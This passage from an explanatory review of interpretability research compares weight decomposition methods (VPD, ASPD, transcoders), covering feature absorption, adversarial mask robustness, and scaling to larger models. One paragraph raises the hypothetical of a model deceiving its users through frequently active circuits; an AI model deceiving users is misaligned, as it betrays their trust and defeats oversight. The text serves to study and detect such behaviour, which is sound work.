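Across random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a write direction and its best match was 0.48 for VPD, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on activations and 0.44 for those trained on the model's output. VPD scored 0.28 for whole pieces, which must match in both their read and write directions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, there is little reason to treat any single piece as one of the network's own units, which was also the problem with unstable latents.

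Absorption can survive too, as the earlier parent and child example shows. Suppose a network passes both features on, with directions *p* and *c*, and the child always occurs with the parent. The natural pieces are *ppᵀ* and *ccᵀ*, and a child input needs both. But the pieces

*p*(*p* − *c*)ᵀ and (*p* + *c*)*c*ᵀ

add up to the same matrix. On the input *p* + *c*, the first reads exactly zero and the second writes the whole vector. On *p* alone, the second reads zero. Each input needs only one piece, and the other is removable by any amount, so VPD's losses favor the absorbed solution.

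This depends on both features having the same strength. If their strengths vary independently, the first piece no longer gives zero on child inputs, and the model needs both pieces again. Absorption should therefore be less of a problem than in a sparse autoencoder, but the masks don't rule it out, and counting the pieces in use would not reveal it.

If a mechanism spans several matrices or dimensions, its rank-one pieces also have to be grouped. In the Goodfire comparison described earlier, grouping pieces by joint activity worked better than grouping them by curvature. Mayner had predicted the opposite and preregistered the Fisher measure as the main method, which makes the result more convincing.

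### How much removal a decomposition should survive

The trained decomposition only partly meets VPD's central requirement, which is that any combination of unneeded pieces can be removed. The table shows how far the output moves from the original as an adversary takes more steps to find harmful masks.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
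| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With random masks, the divergence is about 0.24. Within 160 steps, the adversary can destroy the model's predictions by changing only pieces that VPD marked as unneeded.

Requiring complete resistance would be too strict. In a network with superposition, unused computations each add a little interference, which mostly cancels. If 1,000 of them add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.3, but an adversary that keeps only the positive ones can raise it to about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate each set of masks on a whole batch, which makes it harder to exploit the noise on one input. They don't know how much resistance is enough, and suggest judging it by the changes someone would realistically make to the model. This standard is reasonable for editing, but less reassuring for the larger aim of combining explanations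 of single inputs into an account of the whole network, which relies on the requirement holding in general.

A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the researchers announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, raised a different worry. The method looks for pieces that matter on few tokens, but the most important computations to understand might be active on many. For example, a model that was deceiving its users might use the relevant circuits very often. The reply was that VPD can find such computations. It needed just two pieces to capture one that attends to the previous token, and both are in use on nearly every token.

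According to the reply, VPD would struggle to separate several computations in one layer when every token uses all of them. In theory, it can separate any two that aren't perfectly correlated, but it is unclear whether training would succeed in practice. Dictionaries have the same limit with features that always occur together.

### Larger models

The 67-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reaches models as large as Qwen3.5-27B by using a different kind of sparsity. It factors each weight matrix into units with few read and write connections. At the same fidelity, these units gave smaller or better circuits than learned sparse replacements, and one version of the method needs no data.

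*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activations to make weight decomposition work in larger models. Its method, ASPD, learns a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream together with a set of rank-one weight pieces. Each latent switches one matching piece on or off. The active pieces must reproduce the weight matrix's output, and the same latents must reconstruct the residual stream vector. Each piece is therefore paired with a feature it is supposed to read or write.

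Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of ASPD in which the encoder row that switches a latent on is also the direction the piece reads. ASPD lets the two differ. Cao and colleagues tested it on one matrix in each of three models, including the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B.

The table shows two of their tests. In the first, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five texts, so guessing would score 0.2. In the second, they removed pieces to change one latent of a separate autoencoder. The score compares how selective that change was with how selective it would be if the same number of random pieces were removed, so random removal would score 1.

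| Method | Odd text, Gemma-2-2B | Odd text, Qwen-3-8B | Removal, Gemma-2-2B | Removal, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.62 | 0.57 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.29 | 0.60 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD did no better than chance on Gemma and barely better than chance on Qwen. The setup may have put it at a disadvantage. Cao and colleagues gave it 36,864 pieces for a Gemma matrix of rank 2,304 at most, while VPD's training guide recommends staying within about a factor of two of the number of pieces in use. They also kept the weight of the sparsity penalty the same in all three models, although the guide says it often needs tuning. But neither adjusting the penalty automatically nor ignoring low importances changed their conclusions. Nobody has yet shown that VPD works on a model of this size.

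ASPD gets its results by dropping two requirements that accounted for much of what set weight decomposition apart. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original matrix, and it doesn't have to be possible to remove every combination of the unneeded ones. Cao and colleagues tested each requirement by removing it from a version of VPD and adding it to the transcoder. Removal had mixed effects on VPD, and addition mostly harmed the transcoder, so they left both requirements out of ASPD. Without them, nothing in the objective prevents the pieces from splitting as their number grows, as features do in a dictionary.

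In the Qwen test, the latents also read the residual stream *after* the attention layer has written to it, so the switch for each piece depends partly on output the piece helps compute. This setup works for labeling what a piece writes, but it doesn't explain why the network uses the piece on a given token.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and recovered much of the known circuit for completing sentences such as the one about Alice and Bob. Removing one query piece and one key piece largely suppressed the attention pattern that keeps the model from repeating the wrong name. Some pieces were coarser than expected. For example, one piece represented any token that follows a name, but the circuit would need information about which name it was.
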